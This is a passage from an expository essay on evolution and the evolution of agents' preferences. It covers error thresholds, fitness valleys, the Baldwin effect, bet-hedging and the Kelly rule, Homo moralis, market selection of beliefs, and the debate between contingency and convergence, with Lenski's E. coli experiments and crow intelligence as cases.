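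A more serious criticism concerns lethal mutations. In *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, Claus Wilke argued that there is no threshold if some mutations are lethal, because dead mutants don't compete with the fittest type. Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2007), in *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants*, replied that the proof assumes that genotypes form a single chain, where each can mutate only into its neighbours. Real genomes can mutate at many sites, including several at once. In a model that allows this, the threshold disappears only if nearly all mutants die. For a genome of 1,000 sites with two possible states each, whose fittest type reproduces twice as fast as its nearest mutants, the threshold would disappear only if fewer than one genotype in 500 were viable. They also found that a high rate of lethal mutations can create a threshold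 where there would otherwise be none.

The figure of 23,000 sites is therefore specific to one simple model. The dependence on copying accuracy is more robust, so a design can be too complex for a lineage to maintain even if the lineage reaches it.

### Fitness valleys

A lineage may also fail to reach a good design because the intermediate forms are less fit. Biologists picture fitness as height on a landscape in which similar genotypes are close together. Selection moves a population uphill, so the population can get stuck on a low peak if the way to a higher one leads through a valley.

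The nerve from a giraffe's brain to its larynx may have kept its long route because the intermediate forms leading to a shorter one would have been harmful. It runs down the neck, loops round an artery near the heart and comes back up, although the larynx is close to the brain. In the giraffe's fish ancestors, which had no neck, the same route was short. Each lengthening of the neck required only a slightly longer loop, whereas re-routing the nerve would probably have disrupted the embryo. It's also possible that the mutations needed to re-route it never occurred.

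Random drift can carry a small population across a shallow fitness valley. If each individual has one copy of every gene, a new neutral mutation, one that doesn't affect fitness, has a 1 in N chance of eventually spreading to everyone in a population of N. According to a formula by the geneticist Motoo Kimura, a mutation that reduces fitness by 1% is about a third as likely as a neutral one to spread to everyone in a population of 100, and about one 24-millionth as likely in a population of 1,000.

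A huge population can also cross a valley while the first mutation is still rare, because the second may occur in one of the few cells that have the first. Suppose 10 billion bacteria reproduce once an hour, each mutation has a one in 100 million chance of occurring in a given cell, and the first of two mutations reduces fitness by 10%. About 1,000 cells will have the first mutation at any time, and one of them will acquire the second about every 11 years. A wider valley takes far longer to cross. If the design needs three mutations, and cells with only the first or the first two are 10% less fit, the wait is over 100 million years.

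Many apparent fitness valleys have level paths around them. Solé and colleagues point out that a huge number of gene sequences can produce the same molecular structure or function. These sequences often form a neutral network, in which a population can move between sequences by single mutations without losing fitness.

Such a network greatly increases the number of designs within reach. An RNA molecule with 100 sites has 300 one-step mutants, since each site can change to any of three other letters. After one neutral change, 297 of its 300 one-step mutants are new. A population that spreads along the network can eventually come within a single mutation of a function that was once many mutations away. The best evidence for these networks comes from RNA and proteins, but it's much less clear how often they connect different kinds of body or behaviour.

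### How later constraints change earlier ones

When agents arise without a designer, stability comes first, then selection, then reasoning. Solé and colleagues describe computer models in which droplets of soap-like molecules grow until they become unstable and split. In one model, the droplets reproduce but don't evolve. In another, the mixture of molecules in a droplet affects how soon it divides, so selection can act on differences between mixtures.

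No known organism reproduces without a separate store of information. Chain molecules such as DNA make good stores because almost any sequence of units is about as stable as any other, so they can carry a vast number of different messages. A lineage with such a molecule inherits traits reliably and has plenty of variation. Once selection has begun, it can change which kind of entity persists, as it did when single cells became parts of animals.

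Reasoning comes last, but it develops gradually out of simpler kinds of learning, and learning can change the course of evolution. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896 that learning could do this even though nothing an animal learns enters its genes. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan demonstrated this, now called the Baldwin effect, in a 1987 simulation. Each simulated animal had 20 switches in its brain and benefited only if all 20 were right. Genes could set a switch correctly, wrongly or leave it open, and each animal had 1,000 random tries at setting its open switches.

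An animal born with ten correct switches and ten open ones has about a 62% chance of finding the right combination. With eleven correct and nine open, the chance is about 86%. Learning therefore makes each additional correct gene useful, whereas without it only the full combination would help. Over the generations, genes came to set most of the switches. Some stayed open because an animal with only a few left to learn finds the combination almost at once and gains little from having it at birth.

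Agents also change the surroundings in which selection acts on their descendants, which biologists call niche construction. Beavers, for example, build dams, and their descendants evolve beside the resulting ponds. Most mammals lose the ability to digest milk sugar after weaning, and so did most people until some of them began to keep animals for milk. This practice, which people had invented, gave an advantage to descendants who could digest milk sugar as adults, and the ability spread within a few thousand years.

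### Free-floating rationales

A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. It has a good reason to do this, because it will then get all the food. The chick doesn't know the reason, and the behaviour could evolve without anyone knowing it, because chicks that pushed out eggs left more descendants. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls reasons of this kind free-floating rationales.

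Godfrey-Smith distrusts descriptions of evolution in terms of purposes and strategies, especially when they treat genes as agents, because he thinks they mix metaphor with literal claims and have an unusually strong influence on how people think. He prefers to ask what would happen to a particular mutation if it appeared in a particular population. In a review in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), Dennett replies that Godfrey-Smith often uses such language himself, and that Godfrey-Smith's book contains no case in which it misled biologists.

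The two approaches fit together well enough if we treat a rationale as a claim about the past. The explanation of the cuckoo's behaviour is right only if chicks that left the eggs alone did worse because they had to share their food. Dark feathers that spread because they came with wariness have no such rationale, though we could easily invent one.

The evolutionary rationale for a trait also need not match anything the agent wants. A squirrel can bury nuts without any idea of winter, and people can understand the evolutionary rationale for sexual desire and still use contraceptives.

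## Which preferences and beliefs survive competition

A newly hatched cuckoo pushes eggs out of the nest without needing to compare options. Many other animals can compare options their ancestors never faced and choose the one they like best. Economists have tried to explain why such preferences evolved, and to work out which preferences and beliefs survive when agents with different ones compete.

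### Why animals have wants

Fixed responses fail when conditions change too quickly for natural selection to keep up. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), Robson considered an animal that repeatedly chooses between two gambles, such as two places to look for food, without knowing the odds of either. He showed that if the animal values each amount of food by the number of offspring it tends to produce, a simple rule of thumb based on these values leads to the best long-run result whatever the odds, even if the animal has no beliefs about probabilities. He also proved that any rule that does this well for all possible odds must choose as if it used exactly these values. So organisms can have a reason to act as if they had a utility function even if nobody exploits inconsistent preferences.

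Values also take less to specify than responses. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, points out that an animal that meets its foods two at a time would need a separate response for every pair. With 100 foods, that is 4,950 responses. If the animal can compare two values, it needs only 100 values, one for each food.

Selection can favor animals that value food as well as offspring, even though food matters to selection only as a means to offspring, because one animal has too few offspring to learn from. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an example in which option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, while option B yields two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An animal that tries each option once and keeps the better one, tossing a coin after a tie, ends up with B a third of the time.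 It then averages about 1.56 offspring, while an animal with an inborn liking for A averages 1.67. After 20 generations, the lineage with the inborn liking would be about four times as large as the other.

*Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) gives a similar explanation of why animals like food. Selection over many generations can establish that food is good for an animal, but the animal itself has to learn where the food is today. Great tits are good at this kind of learning. In a 1978 experiment that Robson describes, they chose repeatedly between two options with unknown odds and came within 5% of the best possible payoff.

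How good an outcome feels may have to adjust to what is available. Suppose an animal compares two outcomes but can feel only "high" or "low" about each, and guesses when both feel the same. It makes the fewest mistakes when half of all outcomes feel high, and it then chooses wrongly a quarter of the time. With ten equally common levels of feeling, the error rate falls to 5%. If food becomes more plentiful but the cutoffs between levels stay the same, nearly everything feels high and the animal usually has to guess. In recordings from monkeys' brains, the same neurons responded strongly to whichever of two rewards the monkey preferred, which fits this account.

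Inborn values only have to work in ordinary conditions. Some birds prefer to sit on the largest egg available, which is usually sensible, but they will also try to incubate objects too large to be eggs. In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen (2003) objected that Robson had ignored useful ideas from other work on evolution, and argued that these ideas lead to a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

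### Risks that a whole lineage shares

An animal that maximises its expected number of offspring can belong to a lineage that dies out. Suppose that in each generation, a fair coin toss multiplies numbers by either 1.5 or 0.6, an average of 1.05. If each individual has its own toss, a large lineage grows by very nearly 5% a generation, because the good and bad luck balance out. If one toss decides for everyone, a good generation and a bad one together multiply the lineage by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The square root of this is about 0.95, so the lineage typically shrinks by about 5% a generation.

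| | Separate coins | One coin for all |
|---|---|---|
| Starting size | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Typical size after 100 generations | 1.3 million | about 50 |

The expected size after 100 generations is 1.3 million in both columns. But with a single coin, a few extremely lucky histories account for most of that expectation. The lineage needs at least 56 good generations out of 100 to avoid shrinking, and the chance of that is about 14%.

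Robson's general formula for long-run growth is

Σ pₛ ln(mₛ),

where pₛ is the probability of an environment s and mₛ is the average number of offspring per individual in it. Luck that strikes individuals separately affects only the average inside the logarithm. Luck that strikes everyone together varies the logarithm itself, and the logarithm penalises bad years more than it rewards good ones. A lineage whose members always leave exactly one offspring would therefore outlast the lineage that shares a coin, but the one with separate coins would overwhelm it. No utility function over an individual's own results can represent both choices, because each individual faces the same odds in both gambles.

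The formula can even favour behaviour that lowers an individual's chance of survival. Robson describes an example by the economist Theodore Bergstrom, in which squirrels gather nuts for a winter that may be short or long. A squirrel that gathers enough for a long winter has a 50% chance of surviving the autumn. One that gathers less has a 75% chance, but it starves if the winter is long. If one winter in ten is long, the squirrel that gathers less has a 67.5% chance of surviving the year (0.9 × 75%), against 50% for the one that gathers more. But the first long winter would wipe out a lineage in which every squirrel gathered less.

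The best lineage is one in which each squirrel gathers enough for a long winter with probability 0.3. In a short winter, 67.5% of its members survive, and in a long one, 15% do, which gives a typical survival rate of about 58%. Biologists call this strategy bet-hedging. Some desert plants use a similar one, with only part of their seed sprouting in any one year.

Gamblers know this mathematics as the Kelly rule, which the engineer John Kelly published in 1956. A gambler following the rule stakes the fraction of their wealth that maximizes the average growth of its logarithm. Suppose every unit staked becomes 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chance. Someone who stakes everything typically loses about 5% a round. Someone who stakes a quarter multiplies their wealth by 1.125 or 0.9, a typical gain of about 0.6% a round, and no other fraction does better. A gambler may reasonably prefer a small chance of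 a huge fortune, but after many generations nearly all surviving animals will come from lineages that grew quickly in Kelly's sense, whatever their members preferred.

The difference between shared and separate risks depends on how births and deaths are timed. Robatto and Szentes showed in 2013 that the difference disappears if animals reproduce continuously, at rates that don't depend on age. A lineage that spends half its time growing at a continuous rate of 3% a year and half shrinking at 1% does as well as one that grows steadily at 1%. Robson and Larry Samuelson replied that the difference generally returns once birth or death rates depend on age. Real animals have to grow up before they breed, so this reply seems right, although they also found that shared risk isn't always worse.

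An experiment by Oprea and Robalino tested whether people show this extra caution about shared risks. Each subject chose how many boxes to stack, up to 50, before a laser fired at a random height. The subject earned money for each box if the laser missed the stack and nothing if it hit. Subjects playing alone stacked 19.5 boxes on average, when 25 would have maximised their expected earnings. They took slightly less risk when the same laser threatened the stacks of 30 other people, even though their choice didn't affect anyone else's earnings. The extra caution disappeared when the experiment was set up so that the others tended to lose when the subject won. These results fit the theory, but the effect was small, and a laboratory group of 31 is very different from a lineage. Concern about how they compare with others, whatever its origin, might also make people behave differently when everyone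 faces the same laser.

### Homo moralis

The squirrels' success depended on the weather, but an agent's success often depends on what other agents do. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) asked which preferences would last in that case. In their model, members of a large population meet in pairs, and π(x, y) is the payoff to someone who plays x against someone who plays y. Each person acts on their own preferences, which can be of almost any kind and are hidden from their partner. Only the payoffs determine which preferences spread.

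The answer depends on how often like meets like. Let σ be the probability that someone of a very rare type meets a partner of the same type. If people meet at random, σ is zero. If they meet only their siblings, and each child copies the preferences of one parent at random, σ is 1/2. A rare newcomer who plays y while everyone else plays x earns, on average,

(1 − σ)π(y, x) + σπ(y, y).

Alger and Weibull call an agent *Homo moralis* if its utility function is

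(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x).

The first part is the agent's own payoff. The second is the payoff it would get if its partner acted the same way, which has been compared to Kant's principle that we should act only on rules we could want everyone to follow. The weight on the second part, κ, is called the degree of morality and runs from 0 for a purely selfish agent to 1 for a purely Kantian one.

When κ equals σ, the agent's utility is the payoff of a rare newcomer. A population of such agents therefore behaves in the way that gives a newcomer the highest payoff, and newcomers who behave differently get a lower one. Alger and Weibull proved that these agents resist every rare type that would act differently, provided that their best response is always unique. They also proved that if a population's preferences lead to only one way of behaving, and agents with κ = σ would not behave that way,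 some rare type can invade. This second result assumes that for every possible action, some type always takes it.

A prisoner's dilemma illustrates the result. If both players co-operate, they get 5 each, and if both defect, they get 3 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the co-operator gets 2. A selfish agent defects, because defecting gives it a higher payoff whatever the partner does. In a population where everyone has the same κ between 1/4 and 2/3, each agent co-operates with probability (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ).

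| Degree of morality κ | Chance of co-operating | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 0% | 3 |
| 0.4 | 43% | 4.10 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 4.56 |
| 0.6 | 88% | 4.86 |
| 2/3 or more | 100% | 5 |

Suppose σ is 1/2 and everyone co-operates two thirds of the time, for an average payoff of 4.56. A rare type that always defects gets 3 from its own kind and about 5.67 from everyone else, so it averages 4.33. A rare type that always co-operates gets 5 from its own kind and 4 from everyone else, so it averages 4.5. Both types die out because they average less than 4.56.

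Selfishness is stable in this model when σ is zero, or when no one's payoff depends on what anyone else does. Alger and Weibull think these conditions are unusual, because people tend to deal with relatives, neighbours and others who share their culture. They note that *Homo moralis*, like many real subjects, would give money away in experiments where selfish people would keep it. That is weak evidence for their theory, since several other motives would produce the same generosity.

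### When others can see an agent's preferences

Unlike the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, partners in this model can't read each other's preferences. Suppose one person proposes how to split $10, and both get nothing if the other rejects the split. If the proposer can see that the other person would angrily refuse anything below $5, that person gets $5. If the proposer can't see this, that person gets the same offers as everyone else and loses money by refusing the low ones.

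In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya assumed that people meet at random and proved that when preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in payoffs. When preferences are visible, it must be efficient, meaning that no shared way of playing would give both people more.

For example, suppose two hunters get 3 each if both hunt deer. Anyone who hunts hares gets 2, and anyone who hunts deer alone gets nothing. If everyone hunts hares, a hunter who switches to deer gets nothing, so hare hunting can last. But if hunters can see each other's preferences, a new type can hunt deer with its own kind and hares with everyone else. It gets 2 when it meets the others, as they do, and 3 when it meets its own kind, so it spreads.

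Dekel and colleagues found that, in some games, an inefficient equilibrium can become unstable even if people only rarely see each other's preferences. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, pointed out that this result is about rare signals that fully reveal a person's preferences. If each signal reveals almost nothing, every equilibrium in which a player would lose by changing strategy alone stays stable, however frequent the signals are.

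Visible mistakes can also be advantageous. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007) applies a general method to overconfidence, among other traits. An animal that overrates its strength may win food without a fight if its rivals can see that it won't back down. But wherever a visible trait helps, so does imitating it. Someone who looks angry but would accept $1 gets the same high offers as the angry person, without giving up money by rejecting low ones. If bluffers become common, proposers have no reason to take anger seriously. Results about visible preferences therefore apply only where the signs are hard to fake.

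### Do markets remove mistaken traders?

Some economists have thought that competition for money works like competition for offspring. According to Heifetz and his co-authors, Armen Alchian (1950) and Milton Friedman (1953) held that only firms that act as if they were maximising profits will survive in competitive markets. Friedman made a similar argument about speculators, saying that they can destabilise prices only by losing money. Alchian's own claim was weaker in one respect, because he stressed that a firm survives by making some profit, even if it could have made more.

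According to the market selection hypothesis, markets favour traders with more accurate beliefs. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) found that this holds, other things being equal, in complete markets, where people can trade on every possible event. Long-run survival in these markets depends only on beliefs and patience and, surprisingly, not on attitudes to risk.

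Suppose Ann and Bill bet every day on whether it will rain, and the true chance is 1/2. Ann knows this, but Bill thinks the chance is 3/4. They start with equal wealth and spend the same share of it each day. Each divides the rest between the two bets in proportion to their beliefs, as the Kelly rule recommends. Each wet day multiplies the ratio of Ann's wealth to Bill's by 0.5/0.75, or 2/3, and each dry day doubles it. After ten wet days and ten dry ones, Ann has about 18 times as much as Bill. His beliefs obey the rules of probability, so no one could make a Dutch book against him, but he still loses nearly everything.

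A trader's share of the wealth can shrink towards zero even if her beliefs become accurate. Carol starts out treating every possible chance of rain as equally likely and learns from the weather. Her estimate approaches 1/2, but she makes poor bets while learning. If half of the days are wet, Ann has 8 times Carol's wealth after 100 days and 80 times after 10,000. Blume and Easley proved that, among traders who learn by the rules of probability and whose initial beliefs allow for the truth, those with fewer unknowns to estimate have the advantage.

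A patient agent can outcompete one with more accurate beliefs. If Ann spends 20% of her wealth each day and Bill spends 5%, her wealth typically falls by about 3% a day relative to his, despite her better bets. Natural selection doesn't favor patience in the same way. According to Robson and Robalino, an animal in a growing population gains by breeding early, because offspring born earlier are a larger share of the population. If the population grows by 1% a year and an adult has a 98% chance of surviving the year, an animal needs about 1.03 offspring next year to make up for having one fewer now.

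Markets can also take a long time to remove small errors. If Bill put the chance of rain at 52%, Ann's wealth would take about 2,900 days of betting to grow tenfold relative to his, and new traders with new errors would be arriving in the meantime.

In incomplete markets, where people can't bet on or insure against every event, the hypothesis can fail altogether. Suppose a man wrongly expects a famine. In a complete market he would buy insurance against it, and better-informed people would collect his premiums. If nobody sells such insurance, he might save more instead and end up richer than they are. Blume and Easley showed that attitudes to risk can also affect survival in such markets. Coury and a co-author found that incomplete markets select for a range of beliefs, some of which never become accurate, however patient the traders are. Since no real market offers a bet on every event,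 a trader's wealth is poor evidence that their beliefs are accurate.

### One behaviour, several motives

Selection acts on payoffs, which depend on what agents do, so it can favour one motive over another only if the two sometimes lead to different behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an altruist who cares half as much about the partner's payoff as about their own does not care what would happen if everyone acted alike. Yet a population of such altruists settles on co-operating two thirds of the time, just as *Homo moralis* does when κ is 1/2. People could also co-operate at that rate out of habit. Similarly, a trader could bet well by understanding the weather or by copying someone who does.

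In other situations, these motives lead to different behavior. Suppose two people can move a log, but only if both lift. Each loses 1 by lifting and gains 4 if the log moves. An altruist won't lift if nobody else does, because the effort would help no one, so a population of altruists can get stuck with nobody lifting. *Homo moralis* with κ = 1/2 lifts anyway, because it gives equal weight to losing 1 by lifting alone and to gaining 3 if the partner does the same. Among siblings, where σ is 1/2, a rare type that always lifted would average 1 while the altruists got nothing, so it would spread. Altruists who had played only prisoner's dilemmas would not have faced this threat.

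## Convergence and historical accident in evolution

Altruists who have only ever played prisoner's dilemmas survived because of which games happened to come up. Biologists have argued for decades about how much of the living world depends on accidents like this. If most of it does, the agents on Earth are a poor guide to agents elsewhere, but they are a better guide if lineages tend to reach similar outcomes despite different histories, because crows and people would then be examples of a more general pattern.

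### Gould and Conway Morris

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known case for accident in his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*. The book describes the Burgess Shale, a bed of Canadian rock containing fossils of strange sea animals from about 500 million years ago, soon after the main animal body plans appeared. Gould thought that nobody looking at these animals at the time could have picked out the few lineages that would last. He imagined replaying the tape of life, and doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would evolve again, even in a million replays.

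Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, reaches the opposite conclusion. He is also a palaeontologist and had described some of the fossils in Gould's book. His evidence is convergence, the separate evolution of similar features in different lineages. Some single-celled plankton have an eye with a lens, like ours. One of their relatives lives in the guts of worms and has evolved to resemble a tapeworm, with an attachment organ and segments that break off. Insects have smell receptors with the same folded shape as the light receptors in their eyes, although the two kinds evolved separately.

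Flight evolved at least twice among the theropods, the group of dinosaurs that includes the ancestors of birds. But theropods already walked on two legs and had feathers or something like them, so their own evolution may have been the accident that made flight likely. Conway Morris answers this objection by pointing out that an older group of reptiles produced *Effigia*, which looks so much like a theropod that palaeontologists had mistaken its closest known relative for a dinosaur. He thinks the same reply works at every earlier stage, and that something very like a human was inevitable.

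Conway Morris's case gets weaker as he goes further back in time. Mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in complex cells, seem to descend from bacteria that moved into another cell only once. He suggests that there may have been several such events and that later convergence has hidden the differences between them, but the possibility isn't evidence that this happened.

### Two kinds of contingency

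Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, credit the philosopher John Beatty with noticing that Gould described his experiment in two ways. Sometimes Gould asked what would happen if history ran again from exactly the same starting point, which tests whether chance can lead from one starting point to several outcomes. At other times he asked what would happen if some small early event had been different, which tests whether the outcome is sensitive to earlier events.

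Evolution combines chance with sensitivity to earlier events, since mutations arise by chance and can change which later mutations are useful. Either property can occur without the other. Nobody can predict the next spin of a roulette wheel, but it doesn't depend on the earlier spins. A slight push determines which valley a ball balanced on a mountain ridge rolls into, but the same push always has the same result.

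An urn studied by the mathematician George Pólya also combines them. It starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. Two draws can go as follows.

| Draws | Probability | Red balls out of four |
|---|---|---|
| red, red | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 | 3 |
| red, blue | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 | 2 |
| blue, red | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 | 2 |
| blue, blue | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 | 1 |

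One, two and three red balls are equally likely, and every possible number of reds remains equally likely after more draws. Any particular order of n draws with k reds has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders. Multiplying the two gives the probability of drawing k reds, which is 1/(n + 1) whatever k is. After 98 draws, the urn holds 100 balls and is equally likely to contain any number of reds from 1 to 99.

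But in each run, red's share settles toward a fixed value. If 60 of the 100 balls are red, drawing another red raises red's share only to 60.4%, and there is about a 70% chance that the share will end up within five points of 60%. The earliest draws matter far more. If the first ball drawn is red, red has a 75% chance of ending up in the majority.

There is no reason why 60% was the best mixture, though someone who saw only this urn might look for one. If each draw instead adds a ball of the other colour, red's share approaches one half in every run, because the more common colour is drawn more often and so adds more balls of the less common one. The effects of the early draws fade. After a few thousand draws both urns look settled, and an observer who doesn't know the rules would need to see more runs to tell which mixture was an accident.

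### Lenski's twelve populations

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started an experiment with twelve populations of *E. coli*, all descended from a single cell. The populations live in identical flasks with a little glucose for food. Each day, researchers move a hundredth of each population to fresh liquid, where it grows a hundredfold over six to seven generations. They freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them later.

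By 2018 the populations had been through more than 65,000 generations. All twelve had evolved larger cells and much faster growth, often through mutations in the same genes, though rarely the same mutations. Half of them had evolved much higher mutation rates. Most were about equally fit in their usual flasks, but their fitness differed considerably when researchers gave them other food.

Only one of the twelve populations has evolved the ability to eat citrate when oxygen is present. The liquid contains plenty of citrate, which is there to bind iron, but *E. coli* normally can't bring it into the cell under those conditions. After about 31,000 generations, a lineage in this population began to do so, and the number of cells rose severalfold.

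Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, investigated why this took so long. The trait might have needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any of the populations at any time, or it might have needed other mutations to occur first. If it needed only the rare mutation, bacteria from every stage of the population's history would be equally likely to evolve the trait. If it needed earlier mutations, later bacteria would be more likely to evolve it.

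The researchers revived bacteria from 16 points in the population's history and let them evolve again, thousands of times. They found no cells that could use citrate among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion descended from bacteria of the first 15,000 generations. The trait evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. These bacteria did not have an unusually high overall mutation rate, so something more specific had changed.

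*Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* describes two mutations that are enough to let a strain use citrate fully. One switches on a gene for bringing citrate into the cell, and the other raises the activity of a second transporter. Yet the ability apparently couldn't evolve by this route without earlier mutations.

Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found a reason why strong citrate use did not evolve earlier. In the ancestor, a weak ability to use citrate would have been slightly beneficial. But mutations that greatly improved growth on glucose were spreading, and a rare citrate user could not compete with the cells that carried them. Once those mutations had spread, using citrate weakly became harmful. Between generations 10,000 and 29,000, further mutations made it slightly beneficial again.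 Some of these seem to have helped the cells use acetate, a by-product of glucose. By then no large improvements were spreading through the population, so weak citrate users lasted long enough to improve.

History matters because mutations interact. If a mutation's benefit didn't depend on the rest of the genome, every population would eventually accumulate the same mutations, and their order would affect only the timing.

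### The dispute about citrate

*Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection* (Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich, 2016) reports 46 separate citrate-using mutants. Some had the first necessary mutations after only 12 generations and the refinements within 100. The researchers grew several strains of *E. coli*, including Lenski's original ancestor, on citrate alone or with a very small amount of glucose or glycerol added. In one experiment, the ancestor evolved the trait in 63 days in a liquid equivalent to Lenski's. The main difference from Lenski's experiment was that they moved the bacteria to fresh liquid once a week instead of once a day. The glucose supported only about six generations of growth, so citrate was the main food left for much of the week.

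The mutations were the same kind as those in Lenski's flask. Van Hofwegen and his co-authors concluded that the trait had been rare only because of Lenski's experimental conditions, and that the close similarity of his twelve populations was evidence against Gould's view. In their 2018 review, Blount and colleagues replied briefly that isolating the new mutants had required "prolonged, intense, and focused selection".

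Both results can be right, because the evolution of citrate use is contingent on history under a daily routine and close to inevitable under a weekly one. The 2008 replays compared early and late bacteria under the same conditions, so the difference between them must come from what had happened to the population in the meantime. The 2016 experiments show that the ancestor needed little change to use citrate, and that a weekly routine removes most of the need for a lucky history. That routine gives even a poor citrate user several days with little competition, while a daily one mostly favors rapid growth on glucose.

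Conway Morris had already objected that the contingency was real but "of only parochial relevance". Most other microbes can use citrate, and *E. coli* in the wild sometimes acquires the ability from plasmids, small loops of DNA that pass between bacteria. Some bacterium will almost certainly evolve to eat citrate, but whether a particular flask of *E. coli* will do so depends on what has happened in that flask. Much of the disagreement between Gould and Conway Morris comes from describing outcomes at different levels of detail.

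### What other replays show

Blount, Lenski and Losos surveyed 51 laboratory studies of 17 species, including viruses, yeasts and algae. Populations that started out identical usually changed in the same general direction. They resembled each other most in overall fitness, less in their physical traits, and least in their exact mutations.

Selection can also erase earlier differences. Michael Travisano and colleagues took bacteria from each of Lenski's populations after 2,000 generations and grew them on maltose instead of glucose. Their fitness varied widely at first, because adapting to glucose had affected their growth on maltose in different ways. After 1,000 generations on maltose, their fitness was much more similar. In other experiments, earlier differences lasted, especially when the populations had evolved separately for longer or had come from more different environments.

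Early fitness can also be a poor guide to which lineage will survive. In another of Lenski's populations, one lineage was fitter than its rival early on but later died out. When researchers replayed the competition from frozen samples, the initially less fit lineage tended to win again, because it was more likely to produce mutations with large benefits. The replays showed that the outcome was fairly predictable from the two lineages' genes, though someone who saw it only once might have put it down to luck.

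The evolution of Caribbean anole lizards, which Jonathan Losos studies, is something like a replay in the wild. On each of the four largest Caribbean islands, some anoles have long legs and live low on tree trunks, others have short legs and live on twigs, and others live in the treetops. Lizards that live in the same part of the tree look alike across islands, but they are often more closely related to different-looking lizards on their own island, so the same body types must have evolved repeatedly. In a field experiment, lizards that had to use narrow perches evolved shorter legs.

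Species that evolve to do the same job often resemble each other less when their ancestors were more different. Woodpeckers use a hard beak and a long tongue to get grubs out of wood. The aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, does this with chisel-like teeth and a long thin finger. Each lineage adapted body parts that its ancestors already had. In New Zealand, where the only native land mammals were bats, evolution produced kiwis, moas, flightless parrots and a bat that spends much of its time on the ground, rather than copies of the mammals found elsewhere.

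Examples of both convergence and historical accident are easy to find. Losos says in WashU's *Replaying the tape of life* that collecting more is no longer useful, and that biologists should ask why convergence occurs in some cases and not in others.

### Counting independent origins

To find out how repeatable a feature is, we have to count the times it evolved separately. More than 200 species of chameleon catch insects with a tongue that shoots out of the mouth, but they inherited it from a common ancestor, so they count as one case rather than 200.

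Sabre teeth evolved at least three times among the carnivores (the order that includes cats and dogs), once in an extinct group called the creodonts, and once among South American marsupials. That makes at least five origins, but to know how likely the feature was, we also need the number of lineages that could have evolved it and didn't. Five origins would be half of the lineages if ten faced the right conditions, but only 1% if 500 did. Blount and his co-authors note that biologists rarely know how many lineages could have evolved a feature but didn't.

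Even five separate origins aren't five independent trials. Every sabre-toothed animal was a mammal that already had canine teeth, so evolution only had to lengthen them. A Pólya urn shows how much a shared past can matter. Two urns that start separately end up with shares of red that differ by 33 percentage points on average. If you instead copy an urn when it holds 60 red balls out of 100 and run the two separately, their final shares differ by only about 5.5 points on average. Someone who didn't know about the first 98 draws could easily think a law had produced the agreement.

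Real lineages show the same pattern. Closely related species converge more often than distant relatives, and when they do, they are more likely to use the same genes. This is partly because they inherit similar ways of building a body. Convergence between distant relatives is therefore better evidence of a general pressure, though there are fewer cases of it.

### Intelligence in primates, crows and octopuses

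Conway Morris counts the mental abilities of corvids, the family that includes crows and jays, as an important case of convergence. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs. Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton reported in 2001 that scrub jays that had stolen food from other birds later moved their own hidden food if another bird had watched them hide it. Apes also make tools and keep track of what others have seen. The last common ancestor of crows and apes lived about 320 million years ago, and most of its living descendants show far less of either ability.

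A crow's brain looks very different from an ape's. Mammals have a neocortex, a layered sheet of cells, while the corresponding part of a bird's brain consists mostly of clusters. But a small bird brain can hold many neurons. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues found in 2016 that parrots and songbirds (a group that includes crows) have on average about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass.

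Several studies in 2025 examined how much of this machinery birds and mammals inherited from their common ancestor. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues compared the developing brains of chicks, geckos and mice. (The pallium is the upper part of the forebrain, which includes the neocortex in mammals.) Birds and mammals have similar circuits for processing what they see and hear, but the neurons in them form at different times and in different regions of the embryo, which suggests that the circuits evolved separately.

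Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues found, in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, that chickens, mammals and reptiles share most types of inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons. Many of the chickens' excitatory neurons have diverged, although some still resemble neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. Nikolai Hecker and colleagues found a similar resemblance in the DNA sequences that control which genes those neurons use.

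So crows and apes seem to have evolved similar circuits separately, using many parts they inherited. They are stronger evidence of convergence than two species of monkey would be, but weaker evidence than two animals that had evolved brains from nothing. None of these studies compared crows with apes directly. They examined general features of bird and mammal brains, which chickens and mice also have, so they can't explain why crows became so much better than chickens at solving problems.

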